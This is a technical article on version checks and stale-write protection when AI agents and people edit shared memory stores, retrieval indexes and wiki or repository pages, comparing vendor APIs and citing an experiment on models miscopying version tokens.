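Programs outside the agent can bypass string matching. Letta gives an example of a job that copies customer data into a shared block with `blocks.update()`, which replaces the entire contents. The call sends a block identifier and the new text, but no version. If such a job updated the refund note from a copy it had fetched earlier, it could erase lines that agents had since added with `memory_replace`. Marking the block read-only stops agents' memory tools from changing it, but doesn't stop the job. Letta suggests using read-only blocks for configuration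 that other programs update through the API. The setting also applies to every agent that shares the block, so it can't reserve editing for one of them. Letta advises choosing one agent to make the heavy edits and having the others only add text.

### Similar operations with different guarantees

In *Agent memory*, from the data company Databricks, the `put()` function creates a memory entry at a path or replaces the one already there. Databricks warns that `put()` "isn't atomic", so concurrent writes to the same path can overwrite each other. The sample tool for saving memories calls this function, so an agent built from the sample has no protection against stale overwrites.

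The function has an option to append text, and the warning doesn't exclude it. If `put()` appends by reading the entry, adding a line and saving the result, two agents can add lines to the refund note at the same moment and both writes can succeed, but only one of the new lines will remain. Letta rates its own append tool as safe, so a developer can't tell from the word "append" whether an operation will keep both lines.

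Updating through the web API doesn't protect newer edits either. In the Databricks example, a program looks up the entry by its path and gets back the text, an identifier and the time of the last update. It then sends new text to that identifier without the update time, so the store can't check whether the entry has changed since the program read it. Creating an entry is safer, because `add()` fails with a 409 if one already exists at that path. But this check doesn't compare versions, and a program that responds to the 409 by switching to `put()` loses the protection.

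Databricks' *Memory API reference* describes a different set of addresses, under `/api/2.1/unity-catalog` instead of `/api/2.0/agents`. It offers three ways to edit an entry, and none of them takes a version:

- `replace_all` overwrites the full text.
- `str_replace` replaces a string that must occur exactly once.
- `insert` adds text at a given line number, or at the end if there is no number.

Requiring exactly one match makes string replacement somewhat safer. If a person adds "Exchanges: 30 days." without changing the refund line, "30 days" occurs twice and the store rejects the edit as ambiguous. This requirement wouldn't prevent the error in the earlier case, where the only remaining match was in the exchange rule.

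Inserting by line number can put text in the wrong place if the note has changed since the agent read it. Suppose the agent reads the note and decides to insert the gift-card line at line 4, under the refund rules. A person then adds six lines about shipping at the top. The agent's insertion erases nothing, but it puts a refund rule in the middle of the shipping section. Inserting at the end of the note avoids this, as does replacing a full sentence with the same sentence plus the new line.

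The two sets of Databricks addresses offer different operations, so a developer should check that the documentation matches the address the program calls. A developer can't infer how `put()` behaves in one interface from `str_replace` in the other.

### When the service decides what to write

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, can automatically extract memories from conversations. Microsoft's *Update memories* describes how an application submits conversation items, such as messages, and the service selects what to store and returns a list of the memory operations it performed. The application doesn't specify which memory to change, so it has no particular version to send, and the request has no field for one.

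Two parts of this interface look like version checks but aren't. The `previous_update_id` field identifies an earlier extraction request, not the state of a memory, so that the service can continue from where that request stopped. An update can also end with the status "superseded", which means that a newer extraction request replaced it, not that somebody had edited a memory.

By default, the service waits 300 seconds before it processes a request, and a new request during that time cancels the old one and restarts the wait. Suppose a customer and an agent discuss the 30-day refund period at 10:00, and the application submits the conversation so far every four minutes until 10:28. Extraction then starts at 10:33. If a person corrected the stored refund rule to 14 days at 10:02, the service is processing a statement that has been out of date for half an hour. It may handle the contradiction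 well, but even with the delay set to zero, the application can't make the update depend on the rule being unchanged.

A person or program can also edit a single memory directly. In Microsoft's *Update a memory item*, the request body contains only the new content. If two people correct the same memory from the same starting text, the later edit can therefore erase the earlier one, even if automatic extraction never changes that memory.

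### Questions to ask of any store

The first thing to check is what the store does with a write request that has no condition. If it applies the write, as Anthropic's and Vectara's stores do, a request that leaves out one field can overwrite a newer edit. An organisation can close this gap by putting a small service of its own in front of the store, giving only that service permission to write, and having it reject any update without a hash or version number. This works only if agents and scripts can't reach the store some other way.

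The next step is to check deletes separately from updates. Suppose an agent decides at 10:00 that the refund note is obsolete, a person rewrites the note at 10:02, and the agent deletes it at 10:05. Anthropic accepts an `expected_content_sha256` value on deletes, which would stop this, but the deletion example in its guide omits it. In the Databricks reference, a delete identifies an entry by its path and has no condition, so it could even remove a new note that somebody created at the same path after the agent last looked.

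Renames need their own check because a content hash doesn't cover the path. Anthropic's precondition checks a memory's current text, even when the update renames the memory. The store rejects a rename to a path already in use, so one memory can't overwrite another this way. But if the agent and a person rename the same memory to different unused paths, both requests pass the hash check and the second name replaces the first.

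A rename can also send a correct edit to the wrong place. Anthropic's updates use a memory's identifier, which stays the same when its path changes. Suppose a person moves the refund note to /archive/refunds-2025.md and creates a new note at the old path. The agent's update still has the right identifier and hash, so the gift-card line goes into the archived note. The store's response includes the memory's path, so a program can catch the mistake by comparing that path with the one it read earlier.

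Finally, list every route that can change a record and look for a check on each:

| Store | Documented check on edits | Routes with no documented version check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Optional content hash | API updates without the hash, file writes through the mount |
| Vectara | Optional version number | Updates without the number |
| Letta | String match in `memory_replace` | `memory_rethink`, `blocks.update()` |
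| Databricks | String match in `str_replace` | `put()`, `replace_all` |
| Microsoft | None | Automatic extraction, direct edits |

Consoles and background jobs are easy to leave off this list. People can edit memories in Anthropic's web console, and the guide doesn't say whether the console sends the hash. If it doesn't, a person who leaves the refund note open for ten minutes and then saves it can erase an agent's edit as easily as an agent can erase a person's. Databricks runs memory pipelines that can rewrite, merge, split or delete the entries an agent has saved.

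The store's permissions can reveal write routes that people have forgotten. Databricks warns that anyone with access to a store can read and write every entry in it, including other users' entries. An old import script that still has access could therefore write to any note, even if its author meant it to change only one.

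## Protecting a retrieval index

Many AI systems search a retrieval index, a separate copy of a company's notes, instead of opening the notes themselves. A program called an indexer updates the index when somebody edits a note. A version check on the refund note stops stale writes to the note but not to the index, which is in a different database. The indexer can therefore put "30 days" back into the index while the note still has "14 days", and an agent that searches for the refund period will then give customers the wrong answer.

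### How one note becomes many records

The indexer splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, and uses an embedding model to convert each one into an embedding. Elastic, the maker of Elasticsearch, defines an embedding as an ordered list of numbers that represents data in a multi-dimensional space. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an agent asks a question, the system embeds the question too, and the database returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

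Each passage is usually its own record. A developer in the forum thread *Dense vector field in nested object* describes a typical layout, in which each section of a file becomes one record containing the file's identifier and the section's number, text and embedding.

One edit can therefore change many records. Suppose version 7 of the refund note fills twelve passages, refunds-1 to refunds-12. In version 8, a person cuts the refund period to 14 days and removes some old paragraphs near the top. The remaining text moves up and fills nine passages, most of which start and end in new places. The indexer has to replace nine records and delete three. If it stops halfway, a search can return passages from both versions.

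### How old text gets back into the index

Companies re-index all their notes from time to time, for example to change the embedding model. Such a job can take minutes or hours, and people keep editing while it runs:

| Time | Event | Note | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:55 | Re-indexing job reads all the notes | 30 days | 30 days |
| 10:02 | Person saves version 8 | 14 days | 30 days |
| 10:03 | Indexer processes the edit | 14 days | 14 days |
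| 10:05 | Re-indexing job writes its passages | 14 days | 30 days |

The person's edit survives in the note, so running the indexer again fixes the index. But nothing prompts anyone to rerun it, so the index stays wrong until the next edit or the next full run. If 500 notes each get one edit a day, an average of 3.5 change during a ten-minute job. By the formula given earlier, the chance that at least one changes is 97%, so nearly every unprotected run would put some old text back.

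Google Cloud's *Use ETags for Data Object Concurrency Control* warns that a bulk import can overwrite live updates in its Vector Search 2.0 database. The import file can include an ETag for each record. If a record's ETag is out of date, that record fails to import, but the rest of the job continues. If a record has no ETag in the file, the import overwrites any existing version.

A late message can also bring a deleted note back into the index. Suppose the person saves version 8 at 10:02, but the message to the indexer gets stuck in a queue. At 10:03 an administrator deletes the note, and the indexer removes its passages. At 10:06 the stuck message arrives with the text of version 8. The indexer sends an upsert, a request that replaces a record or creates it if there is none, and the passages return. This error can last longer than the first, because nobody will edit the deleted note and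 trigger an update that corrects the index.

### Sequence numbers and external versions in Elasticsearch

Elasticsearch divides an index into shards, each holding some of the records. One copy of each shard, the primary, accepts writes and passes them to the other copies. According to Elastic's *Optimistic concurrency control*, the primary gives each operation a higher sequence number than the last. A program that reads a passage gets this number and another called the primary term. It can send both with its write, as `if_seq_no` and `if_primary_term`, and Elasticsearch rejects the write with a 409 error if the passage has changed since the program read it.

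The primary term goes up when a different copy takes over as primary, according to *Optimistic concurrency control (versioning)*, a set of study notes on Elasticsearch. The check includes the term because a new primary can reuse a sequence number. Suppose the primary gives number 841 to an edit of refunds-3 in term 3. A program reads the edited passage, and the primary's machine fails before the edit reaches another copy. The copy that takes over has operations only up to 840, so it can give 841 to a different edit of refunds-3. If the program sent only 841, its write would pass and erase that edit. Since the program also sends term 3 and the new edit belongs to term 4, Elasticsearch refuses the write.

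This check suits programs that edit passages in place, such as one that reads a passage, looks up its topic in another system and adds a tag. A reply in the forum thread *Concurrency control of Update* recommends it for updates that a program has to calculate outside Elasticsearch.

Checking the index's sequence number doesn't reliably stop the re-indexing job. Just before writing at 10:05, the job could fetch the current sequence number of refunds-3, which belongs to the 14-day text, and send it with the 30-day text. The check would pass because nobody changed the index record in the few milliseconds between the fetch and the write. A sequence number issued by the index can't show whether the job's text is older than the text in the index, which is what matters here.

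External versioning makes that comparison by applying the ordering rule described earlier to the note's own version number. The indexer sends that number, as in `version=7&version_type=external`, and the job gets a 409 because 7 isn't higher than the stored 8. Elastic's *Index API* page for an older release describes this option, and its current *stack es index cli command* reference still lists both kinds of check.

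Requiring each update to directly follow the previous version would be too strict for an index. A developer in the thread *Conditional updates with Update API* noted that one missing message would then block every later update. With the ordering rule, version 9 can replace version 7 even if version 8 never arrived.

External versioning has some limits in practice:

- If a request has no version, Elastic runs it without any check.
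- It works only with requests that send the whole passage. Elasticsearch's update operation, which changes part of a record, doesn't support it.
- Elasticsearch refuses a second write with the same number, even when the content should change. In *Reindexing a document with same version number but with different metadata*, a developer ran into this after an administrator chose extra fields to index for documents whose version hadn't changed.

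The `external_gte` setting accepts a write whose version number equals the stored one, but Elastic warns that it can lose data if used incorrectly. A safer option is to combine the note's version with a number for the indexing method. If method 2 writes version 8 as 8002, method 3 can replace it with 8003, and method 2 can still replace that with version 9, written as 9002.

Operators who rely on sequence numbers should also check that the index has them enabled. Elastic's *General index settings* describes an experimental option, `index.disable_sequence_numbers`, that turns them off to save storage. Programs then can't use `if_seq_no`, and some bulk updates may silently overwrite concurrent changes. The option can't be changed after the index is created.

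### Why a deletion needs a marker

An external version number protects a passage only while Elasticsearch stores that number. After a deletion, Elasticsearch keeps the deletion's version number for 60 seconds by default. If the administrator's deletion at 10:03 has version 9, Elasticsearch refuses a version 8 message that arrives at 10:03:40. By 10:06 it has discarded the deletion's version number, so it accepts the version 8 message as a new passage.

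Operators can lengthen this period with the `index.gc_deletes` setting, but not indefinitely. In the forum thread *Questions regarding index.gc_deletes*, a developer asked about setting it to 100 years. A user called ywelsch replied that Elasticsearch keeps this information in memory, so a restart erases it and a very long period would eventually exhaust the memory. Ywelsch advised replacing each deleted document with a small record marked "deleted" and excluding these records from searches. The marker has a version number like any other record, so a message with a lower number fails however late it arrives.

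### Conditions on a stored field

Some databases have no built-in version system but let a program make a write conditional on any stored field. *Points*, part of the documentation for the Qdrant vector database, shows a write that applies only if the record's `version` field equals 2 and that sets the field to 3. Qdrant doesn't increase the number automatically, so every program that changes a passage has to increase it.

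For an index, the condition can require the stored version to be lower than the new one:

`"update_filter": {"must": [{"key": "version", "range": {"lt": 8}}]}`

By default, Qdrant inserts a missing record regardless of the condition. The `update_only` mode prevents this, and Qdrant recommends it for conditional updates. But an indexer can't use that mode for a note's first version, because its passages aren't in the index yet. It has to allow insertions and rely on deletion markers to stop old notes from coming back.

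The same applies to `insert_only`, which Qdrant suggests for background jobs that move an index to a new embedding model. The job adds only passages that live updates haven't written, so it can't replace the 14-day text. But if somebody deletes a note while the job is running, the job can add the note's passages again because they are missing from the index.

Qdrant can also keep several copies of each record. *Consistency Guarantees* explains that Qdrant writes to the copies in parallel and, by default, may reorder the writes. Suppose two programs both require version 7 and write different text as version 8. If each copy checks the condition separately, one copy could end up with the first program's text and another with the second's. Setting `ordering=strong` sends both writes through one leader, but writes may fail while the leader is down. Order matters less under the lower-than rule,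 because a copy ends up with version 9 whether it receives version 8 or version 9 first.

The turbopuffer search database offers a similar condition, `upsert_condition`, and its documentation includes a version check as an example. turbopuffer skips any record that fails the check and applies the others in the same request. The response counts the records written, so if an indexer sends nine passages and the count is six, three failed. Here too, the database creates missing records without applying the check. According to turbopuffer's *Guarantees*, the check and the write happen atomically.

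### Which databases check the version of a passage

Pinecone, another vector database, doesn't offer a version check when a program upserts passages. Pinecone's *Upsert records* (2026) lists request fields for the records and their namespace, but none for a condition. If a record with the same identifier already exists, the new record overwrites it.

Pinecone's separate update operation can apply a change to every document that matches a filter, but only to metadata. A filter on a stored version therefore can't be used to control replacement of a passage's searchable text or embedding. The operation also accepts unknown parameters, so a developer who adds an invented `if_version` field would get a success response but no protection.

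Azure AI Search uses ETags mostly to protect settings, and apparently not to protect passages. Microsoft's *Manage concurrency in Azure AI Search* lists indexes, indexers, data sources, skillsets, knowledge bases and synonym maps as the resources the service checks. The ETag of an index, for example, stops two administrators from overwriting each other's field definitions. The list doesn't include documents, the records that hold the passages, so a slow job could still replace newer passages with old text.

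Algolia, a hosted search service, can accept an update only if its version number matches the stored one, or only if it is higher. *Handling concurrency with versioning* says Algolia gives no feedback when it rejects an update, so the indexer has to wait, fetch the record and compare it with what it sent. Chroma, an open-source vector database, lets a program read several records and then commit its changes only if none of those records has changed. *Conditional Transactions* says the program must read them with `get`, because Chroma doesn't allow search queries in a transaction.

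| Database | Documented version check on passages | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Exact match, or higher than stored | Forgets deleted versions after 60 seconds by default |
| Qdrant | Condition on a stored field | Inserts missing passages by default |
| turbopuffer | Condition on stored fields | Creates missing passages |
| Google Vector Search 2.0 | ETag | Bulk imports can omit it |
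| Chroma | Records read must be unchanged | Passages added since the read don't count |
| Algolia | Exact match, or higher than stored | Gives no feedback on a refusal |
| Pinecone | None | Upserts always overwrite |
| Azure AI Search | None | ETags protect settings only |

For databases not in this table, such as Weaviate and Milvus, treat upserts as unconditional until the documentation or a test shows otherwise.

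### Replacing all of a note's passages together

The version check has to cover the whole note, because checking each passage separately can let old passages back in, even if the database does it correctly. Suppose the index holds the nine passages of version 8, and the slow job tries to write twelve from version 7. The database rejects refunds-1 to refunds-9 because their version is too low. But refunds-10 to refunds-12 no longer exist in the index, so the database creates them, and the index now has nine new passages and three old ones.

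In Elasticsearch, the simplest way to protect the index is to store each note as one document with its passages nested inside. One external version number then covers all the passages, and a single write replaces them together. The indexer has to send every passage after every edit, but this adds little work for notes of ordinary length.

Where passages are separate records, the indexer can keep one extra record per note, the page record, which gives the version that searches should use. The page record can live in an ordinary relational database. For the refund note, the process is:

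1. The source store saves version 8 and notifies the indexer.
2. The indexer reads the note from the source, getting the text and version number in one response. If the note has already reached version 9, it indexes that instead.
3. It writes the nine passages under new identifiers, such as refunds-v8-1, and stores the path and version with each. The passages of version 7 stay where they are.
4. It waits until all nine are searchable.
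5. It switches the page record to version 8, but only if the record has a lower number.
6. A clean-up job later deletes the old passages.

Step 5 is one conditional statement:

`UPDATE pages SET indexed_version = 8, deleted = false WHERE path = '/policies/refunds.md' AND indexed_version < 8`

After each search, the program looks up the page records for the results and drops any passage whose version isn't the current one. Searches therefore use version 7 until the switch and version 8 afterwards. If the slow job writes its twelve passages from version 7 after the switch, they get their own identifiers and don't overwrite anything. The slow job can't switch the page record back, so searches ignore those passages until the clean-up job removes them.

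This design also works with Pinecone, because only the page record needs a conditional write. The wait in step 4 matters there because new passages can take a moment to appear in searches. Pinecone numbers the writes to each namespace of a serverless index and returns the latest indexed number with every query. The indexer can continue once that number reaches the number of its last write. In Elasticsearch, the `refresh=wait_for` option serves the same purpose.

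A search that runs during the switch may find passages from version 7 just before the page record changes to 8. The program would then drop them all and miss the refund note, so it should search again whenever it drops a passage. It should also ask for more results than it needs, because old passages can take up places in the results until the clean-up job has run.

To delete the note, the indexer sets the page record to version 9 with `deleted = true`. Searches immediately stop returning the passages, and the clean-up job can erase the text. The page record stays as the deletion marker, and the version 8 message that arrives at 10:06 can't change it because 8 is lower than 9. A marker holds little more than a path and a number, so a million would take up perhaps a hundred megabytes, and there is rarely a reason to delete them.

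The note's version numbers must keep rising for this to work. If somebody creates a new refund note at the same path, it has to start at version 10, because the marker would block version 1. Similarly, if restoring the source from a backup takes the note back to version 6, the index rejects new edits until its version number passes the one stored in the index. The administrator should raise the restored versions above any number already in the index, then re-index the notes. Content hashes and random identifiers can't replace version numbers, because neither shows which version is newer.

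Some databases can make the switch without keeping the page record in another system. In Chroma, the indexer can keep the page record beside the passages, read it by its identifier, and commit the new passages and the new version number in one transaction. Reading only the existing passages wouldn't be enough, because Chroma doesn't detect passages that another program adds after the read. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes how Chroma's own Foundation system stores its wiki pages as passages and updates each page atomically.

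For a full rebuild, a team can fill a new copy of the index and switch to it once it is complete. Pinecone supports this with namespace aliases. An application searches through an alias, which Pinecone can atomically point at a different namespace. During the rebuild, the indexer must send every edit and deletion to both copies. Otherwise, the switch brings back the old text of every note that changed in the meantime.

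### Why search results shouldn't supply the write token

An agent that finds the refund note through a search gets a passage and perhaps its version number. The passage may be out of date, so the number is not a reliable token for an edit to the source. Elasticsearch makes changes visible to searches once a second by default, or every five seconds in its serverless version. Over 99.8% of turbopuffer queries return current data, but after heavy writing the results can lag by up to about an hour. In Qdrant, repeated searches can reach different copies, so a passage may appear, disappear and appear again. The indexer adds its own delay to these.

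If the text and the version number both come from version 7, the source rejects the agent's write and the 14-day edit is safe. The agent has still wasted several minutes on text that was already out of date when it started.

A version check can't protect an edit if the agent sends a version number newer than the text it copied. Suppose an indexer reads the note's text just before the person saves at 10:02 and fetches the version number just after the save. It then labels the 30-day text as version 8. If an agent copies that text and sends it to the source with version 8, the write will pass the check and erase the 14-day edit. The same thing can happen if an agent drafts from an old passage, searches again before writing, and takes the version number from the newer result.

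A passage is also only part of a note, so an agent that writes back whole notes can't work from it. The agent should use the search only to find the path, /policies/refunds.md, and then read the full note from the source before drafting. The source can return the text and its version token in the same response, so the two will match.

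## Carrying the token from the read to the write

When the refund agent reads the note at 10:00, the store returns the text with its version token. The agent drafts for five minutes, and the write at 10:05 must include a token. The version check protects the person's edit only if that token came with the text the agent started from. The store can't verify this, because it receives only a token and new text and has no record of what the agent read.

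Agent tools get the token in one of three ways. In this table, the runtime is the ordinary program that runs around the model and carries out its tool calls.

| Source of the token | At the read | At the write |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model sees the text and "version 7" | The model writes 7 into its tool call |
| The runtime | The runtime records that the agent read version 7 | The runtime adds 7 to the request |
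| A fresh lookup | Nobody keeps the version | The write tool asks the store for the current version and sends that |

If the model or the runtime sends version 7, the store refuses the 10:05 write and the refund period stays at 14 days. If it looks up the version again and sends the new number instead, the store accepts the write, which erases the person's edit.

### Why a fresh token doesn't protect the edit

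Suppose the agent's write tool takes a path and some text, and looks up the version itself:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent reads the note | Version 7, 30 days |
| 10:02 | Person saves a new refund period | Version 8, 14 days |
| 10:05:00.00 | Agent calls the write tool with its 30-day text | |
| 10:05:00.01 | Tool asks the store for the current version | ETag "8" |
| 10:05:00.06 | Tool sends the 30-day text with If-Match "8" | Accepted as version 9, 30 days |

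The store worked correctly, since nobody changed the note between the lookup and the write. But the check covered only those 50 milliseconds and left out the five minutes the agent spent drafting. By the formula given earlier, if other people make six edits an hour, the store would refuse about one write in 12,000, and more than a third of the writes it accepted would erase somebody's edit.

This error is easy to miss in a code review because the request includes an If-Match field and the server enforces it. Following sound advice can also lead to it. *The Dual-Writer Race*, a tianpan.co essay on agents and people editing the same calendar event, quotes a guide to Microsoft Planner: "always fetch immediately before update, never cache ETags." This works if the program bases its edit on what it has just fetched, but causes the error if the program fetches only the ETag and sends text it wrote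 earlier.

A late lookup is safe when the tool also makes the edit. Suppose the agent calls `add_line` with only the sentence about gift cards. The tool fetches version 8, adds the sentence and sends the result with token 8. The refund period stays at 14 days because the tool edited version 8. The agent's sentence may still rely on something the agent read in version 7, but the tool overwrites only text it has fetched.

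### How often models miscopy the version

Zheng and colleagues, whose PostgreSQL experiment appears earlier, also tested models that had to supply the version themselves. Their test system, ShiftGuard, showed a model the state of a resource and collected a proposed action. Each proposal named the action, the resource and the version the model expected to find. Three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, each produced 1,152 proposals covering all sixteen operations.

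The researchers saved these 3,456 proposals and replayed them on the database against the same competing changes. One replay used the version each model had written, and another used the version the runtime had recorded at the read. The proposals were identical, so any difference came from the source of the version. Unsafe writes resulted from 4.9% of decisions when the replay used the models' versions and from none when it used the runtime's.

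All the unsafe writes came from Phi-4-mini, which gave a version other than the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. Suppose it reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and is at version 17. The snapshot then fails a second validation, which moves it to version 18. If the model's proposal mistakenly gives 18 instead of 17, the database finds a match and promotes the failed snapshot. The researchers don't explain why Phi-4-mini made these mistakes. It may have taken "expected version" to mean the version its write would create. A field called `version_you_read` would be harder to misunderstand.

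The researchers also tested a fourth small model, then repeated the experiment on different hardware and added two larger models. The table gives the share of decisions that led to an unsafe write. For models included in the first run, the figures without a check come from that run.

| Model | No check | Model's version, first run | Model's version, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
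| Gemma4-8B | 41.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34.6% | 14.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.7% | 14.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.5% | Not run | 1.1% |
| Gemma4-31B | 41.7% | Not run | 0.1% |

In Llama-3.2-3B's second run, the version check stopped only about a quarter of the unsafe writes that would have happened without it. The runtime's version of the check stopped all unsafe writes for every model in both runs.

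Miscopying also caused needless refusals. Gemma4-8B made no unsafe writes in the first run, but only 38.5% of its decisions ended in a safely completed task, compared with 43.2% when the runtime supplied the version. The proposals were the same, so Gemma4-8B must have written some wrong versions too. These happened to match nothing, so the store rejected writes it should have accepted.

The experiment doesn't show how often today's strongest models would miscopy a version, because it used open models compressed to run on local hardware, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The low rates for the two larger models suggest that stronger models make fewer unsafe writes, but size isn't the only factor, since Qwen3.5-27B did slightly worse than the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The researchers also introduced harmful changes far more often than one would expect in normal work, and the percentages depend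 on that frequency.

The test was easier than real use in one way, because each model had a short prompt and only one proposal to make. An agent in a long session may have read the refund note three times, so its context contains versions 7, 8 and 9. It then has to match the right number to the text it is editing. If it edits the text of version 7 but submits the number 9, the write will pass the check as long as version 9 is still current. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this, and I wouldn't assume that a model that copies version numbers accurately also matches them to the right text.

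When a model has to carry the token, a long random value is safer than a counter. ShiftGuard used whole numbers, so a wrong guess had a fair chance of matching the current version. If a model miscopies a content hash or a random identifier, the result will almost certainly match nothing, and the store will refuse the write. This delays the agent but prevents it from overwriting a newer edit.

### Keeping the token in the runtime

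The runtime can do this with a short list of what each agent has read:

1. When the agent reads a note, the runtime saves the path and token, and passes the text to the model.
2. When the agent writes to that path, the runtime adds the saved token to the request.
3. If it has no token for that path, it refuses the write and tells the agent to read the note first.
4. After a successful write, it saves the new token from the store's response. Otherwise the agent's own edit would cause the store to refuse its next one.

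A fresh lookup tends to appear at the third step. After a restart the list may be empty, and the easiest way to make the write succeed is to fetch the current version from the store. The runtime has to report an error instead.

The runtime should save a token only when the matching text has reached the model. If the runtime refreshes its copy of the refund note in the background at 10:03 and saves token 8, but the model still has only the 30-day text, the 10:05 write would pass the version check. The same problem occurs if two agents share one token list. The first agent reads version 7, the second reads version 8, and the runtime attaches 8 to the first agent's write. Each agent, including any helper agent that the main one starts, needs its own list.

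Repeated reads by one agent are harder to handle. Suppose the agent drafts from version 7, reads version 8 at 10:04 to check a detail, then sends the old draft. A runtime that keeps the latest token will attach 8, and the store will accept the 30-day text. The model has seen "14 days" by then, but it may not have changed its draft. A stricter runtime keeps the first token until a write succeeds or the store refuses one. This blocks the old draft, but it also causes a needless refusal whenever the agent has properly redone its work from version 8.

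tianpan.co recommends a different arrangement, in which every read tool returns a version to the model and every write tool refuses a call without one. This prevents silent unconditional writes, and it suits developers who control the tools but not the runtime. It still depends on the model's copying, which is what failed in ShiftGuard.

### Files on GitHub

Many teams keep their documentation in GitHub repositories, where people and agents edit the same files. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository contents* describes a version check for these edits. A program that reads a file gets the text and a value called `sha`, a hash of the file's content. To update or delete the file, the program has to send this token back, and GitHub lists 409, Conflict, among the possible responses. The memory stores described earlier don't require a token for updates.

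For files between 1 and 100 MB, a program can't get the text and its `sha` from one response. One format returns the raw text, and another returns the file's details, including the `sha`, but no text. If somebody edits the file between the two requests, the program may pair old text with a new `sha`. It can avoid this by computing Git's hash from the text it received.

Even when a service requires a token for a write, a connector can look up a fresh one. A connector is a program that gives an agent tools for using another service, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such tools. *Create or update file content*, from the workplace search company Glean, documents the company's GitHub tool, in which the `sha` is optional. If the agent leaves it out, the tool fetches the current one. Glean warns that this "may overwrite concurrent changes" and advises always sending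 the `sha` when an edit starts from a read.

Glean also advises resolving a conflict by retrieving the latest `sha` and retrying the update with it. An agent that retries with the new `sha` but resends its old text makes the fresh-token error. To avoid this, it has to redo its edit on the latest text before retrying.

Models also leave the token out when they should send it. LuluBeatson (2025) changed the description of a GitHub tool's `sha` parameter to make clear that updates require it, because an agent had tried to update a file without sending it. The omission does no damage on GitHub, which would reject the request, but it turns off the protection in Glean's tool.

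Another common tool, `push_files`, saves several files at once and has no place for a version. Glama's *push_files*, a listing in a directory of connectors, shows five inputs: the owner, repository, branch, files and commit message. As advancedresearcharray explains in *fix* (2026), a proposed change to GitHub's own connector, the tool works in four steps:

1. It looks up the latest commit on the branch. A commit is a saved state of the whole repository.
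2. It builds a new list of files from that commit, using the agent's text for the files it is saving.
3. It creates a new commit from the list.
4. It moves the branch to the new commit.

GitHub says that in the second step, the new entries overwrite existing ones with the same path. Suppose the refund note is in a repository and the person commits the 14-day edit at 10:02. At 10:05 the tool starts from the person's commit, replaces the note with the agent's 30-day text and moves the branch. The person's commit stays in the history, but the current file is wrong.

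GitHub does refuse to move the branch if somebody else commits between the first and fourth steps. Like any fresh lookup, this check covers only the moment of writing. The proposed change would make the tool start again from the latest commit after a refusal. This helps when the two commits changed different files, which is likely in the busy sessions that prompted the proposal. If both changed the refund note, the retry would erase the edit that GitHub's refusal had just protected.

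A safer `push_files` would take the `sha` of each file the agent had read. The tool would look up the latest commit, compare those values with the ones there, and stop if any differed. If another commit reached the branch in the short time between the comparison and the save, GitHub would refuse to move the branch.

### Pages in Confluence

Confluence, Atlassian's wiki for companies, numbers the versions of each page. A program that updates a page must send the current version number plus one, according to the API documentation quoted in Atlassian's *Updating a 'published' page to 'draft' status using REST API v2*. An agent that read version 7 of the refund page therefore sends 8. If the person has already saved version 8, Confluence requires 9 and rejects the agent's update.

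Confluence can calculate a page's next version number, but it requires developers to send that number with each update because it has no other way to tell which version the new text is based on. Developers often see the number as a formality. In the forum post *Missed opportunity v2 Confluence REST API*, Rick asks why a developer has to provide a version number that can only go up by one.

The error message makes it easy to get around the check. Atlassian's *Unable to update draft for pages using REST API v2* reproduces a 409 response that includes both the current version number and the one the program sent. An agent that receives this response can add one to the current number and resend its old text without seeing the person's edit.

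Many programs avoid the error by looking up the number just before they write. MyaHauck, in *Lag in updating page version number v2 Confluence REST API*, describes a script that does this before every update. That may be harmless for a page that only the script changes. Several agent connectors use the same method on pages that people edit too:

- Glama's *update-confluence-page* describes a tool that fetches the current version if the agent doesn't give one. The developer presents this as a way "to prevent conflicts". It does prevent the error message, but the overwrite still happens.
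- *Confluence pages*, a guide to another connector, tells users that the page version is "auto-incremented". Its example of an update has a page identifier, a title and the new content, but no version.

Other connectors have the model supply the version. The tool in Glama's *update_confluence_page* requires a version, described as the "Current version number of the page". A careful model could follow that description by looking up the newest number just before writing, and so overwrite edits made since it read the page. "The version you read" would be better wording. Glean's *Update page* also has the agent pass a version, and a mismatch can make the update fail without changing the page.

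Atlassian's own connector may handle this better. In its announcement of new agent features for Confluence, Atlassian promises that "a stale edit is rejected rather than quietly overwriting a teammate", but doesn't explain how the connector knows which version the agent read. Once a model has read a page, the text in its context is a copy, even though Atlassian says agents work on the live page itself.

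The size of each edit matters too. Atlassian's feature request *Support partial/targeted page updates (node-level edits) to avoid full-page rewrites* reported that the connector made the model send the entire page to change one line. Atlassian's *Supported tools*, last updated in November 2026, lists an update tool that can replace content or make smaller edits. If the agent adds only the gift-card line, it doesn't need to send "30 days" back.

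### MediaWiki, Google Docs and shared notes

MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, lets a program use the `baserevid` field to send the identifier of the revision it started from. If somebody has edited the page since then, MediaWiki tries to combine the two sets of changes, and reports an edit conflict if they overlap. The field is optional, and a program that leaves it out loses this protection. MediaWiki can also ignore conflicts between two edits from the same account, which is convenient for a person who saves twice. But if several agents share one bot account, one agent's stale text could replace another's edit without an error.

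The Google Docs API lets a program choose whether a stale edit is rejected or merged. When the program reads a document, it also gets a revision identifier. If it sends that identifier back as `requiredRevisionId`, Google rejects the whole request when the document has changed since the read. If it sends the identifier as `targetRevisionId`, Google merges the edit with other people's changes, as it would for somebody typing in the document.

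`targetRevisionId` and `requiredRevisionId` are both optional. Many edits in this API use character positions, so without a revision identifier the gift-card line can land in the wrong place, as it can with Databricks' line numbers. If the agent sends `targetRevisionId`, Google can adjust the position. `requiredRevisionId` is safer for a policy, because a person's new paragraph might change what the agent ought to write.

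Hjarni is a small notes service for people and AI assistants. Its *Conflict-safe note editing* explains that a second save used to overwrite the first without warning. Every read now includes a `lock_version`, which the model can send back with its update, and the server rejects the update if the number is out of date. Because every read includes the number, the model has little reason to look up a new one. But the check is optional for agents, so a model that leaves out the number can still overwrite a person's edit.

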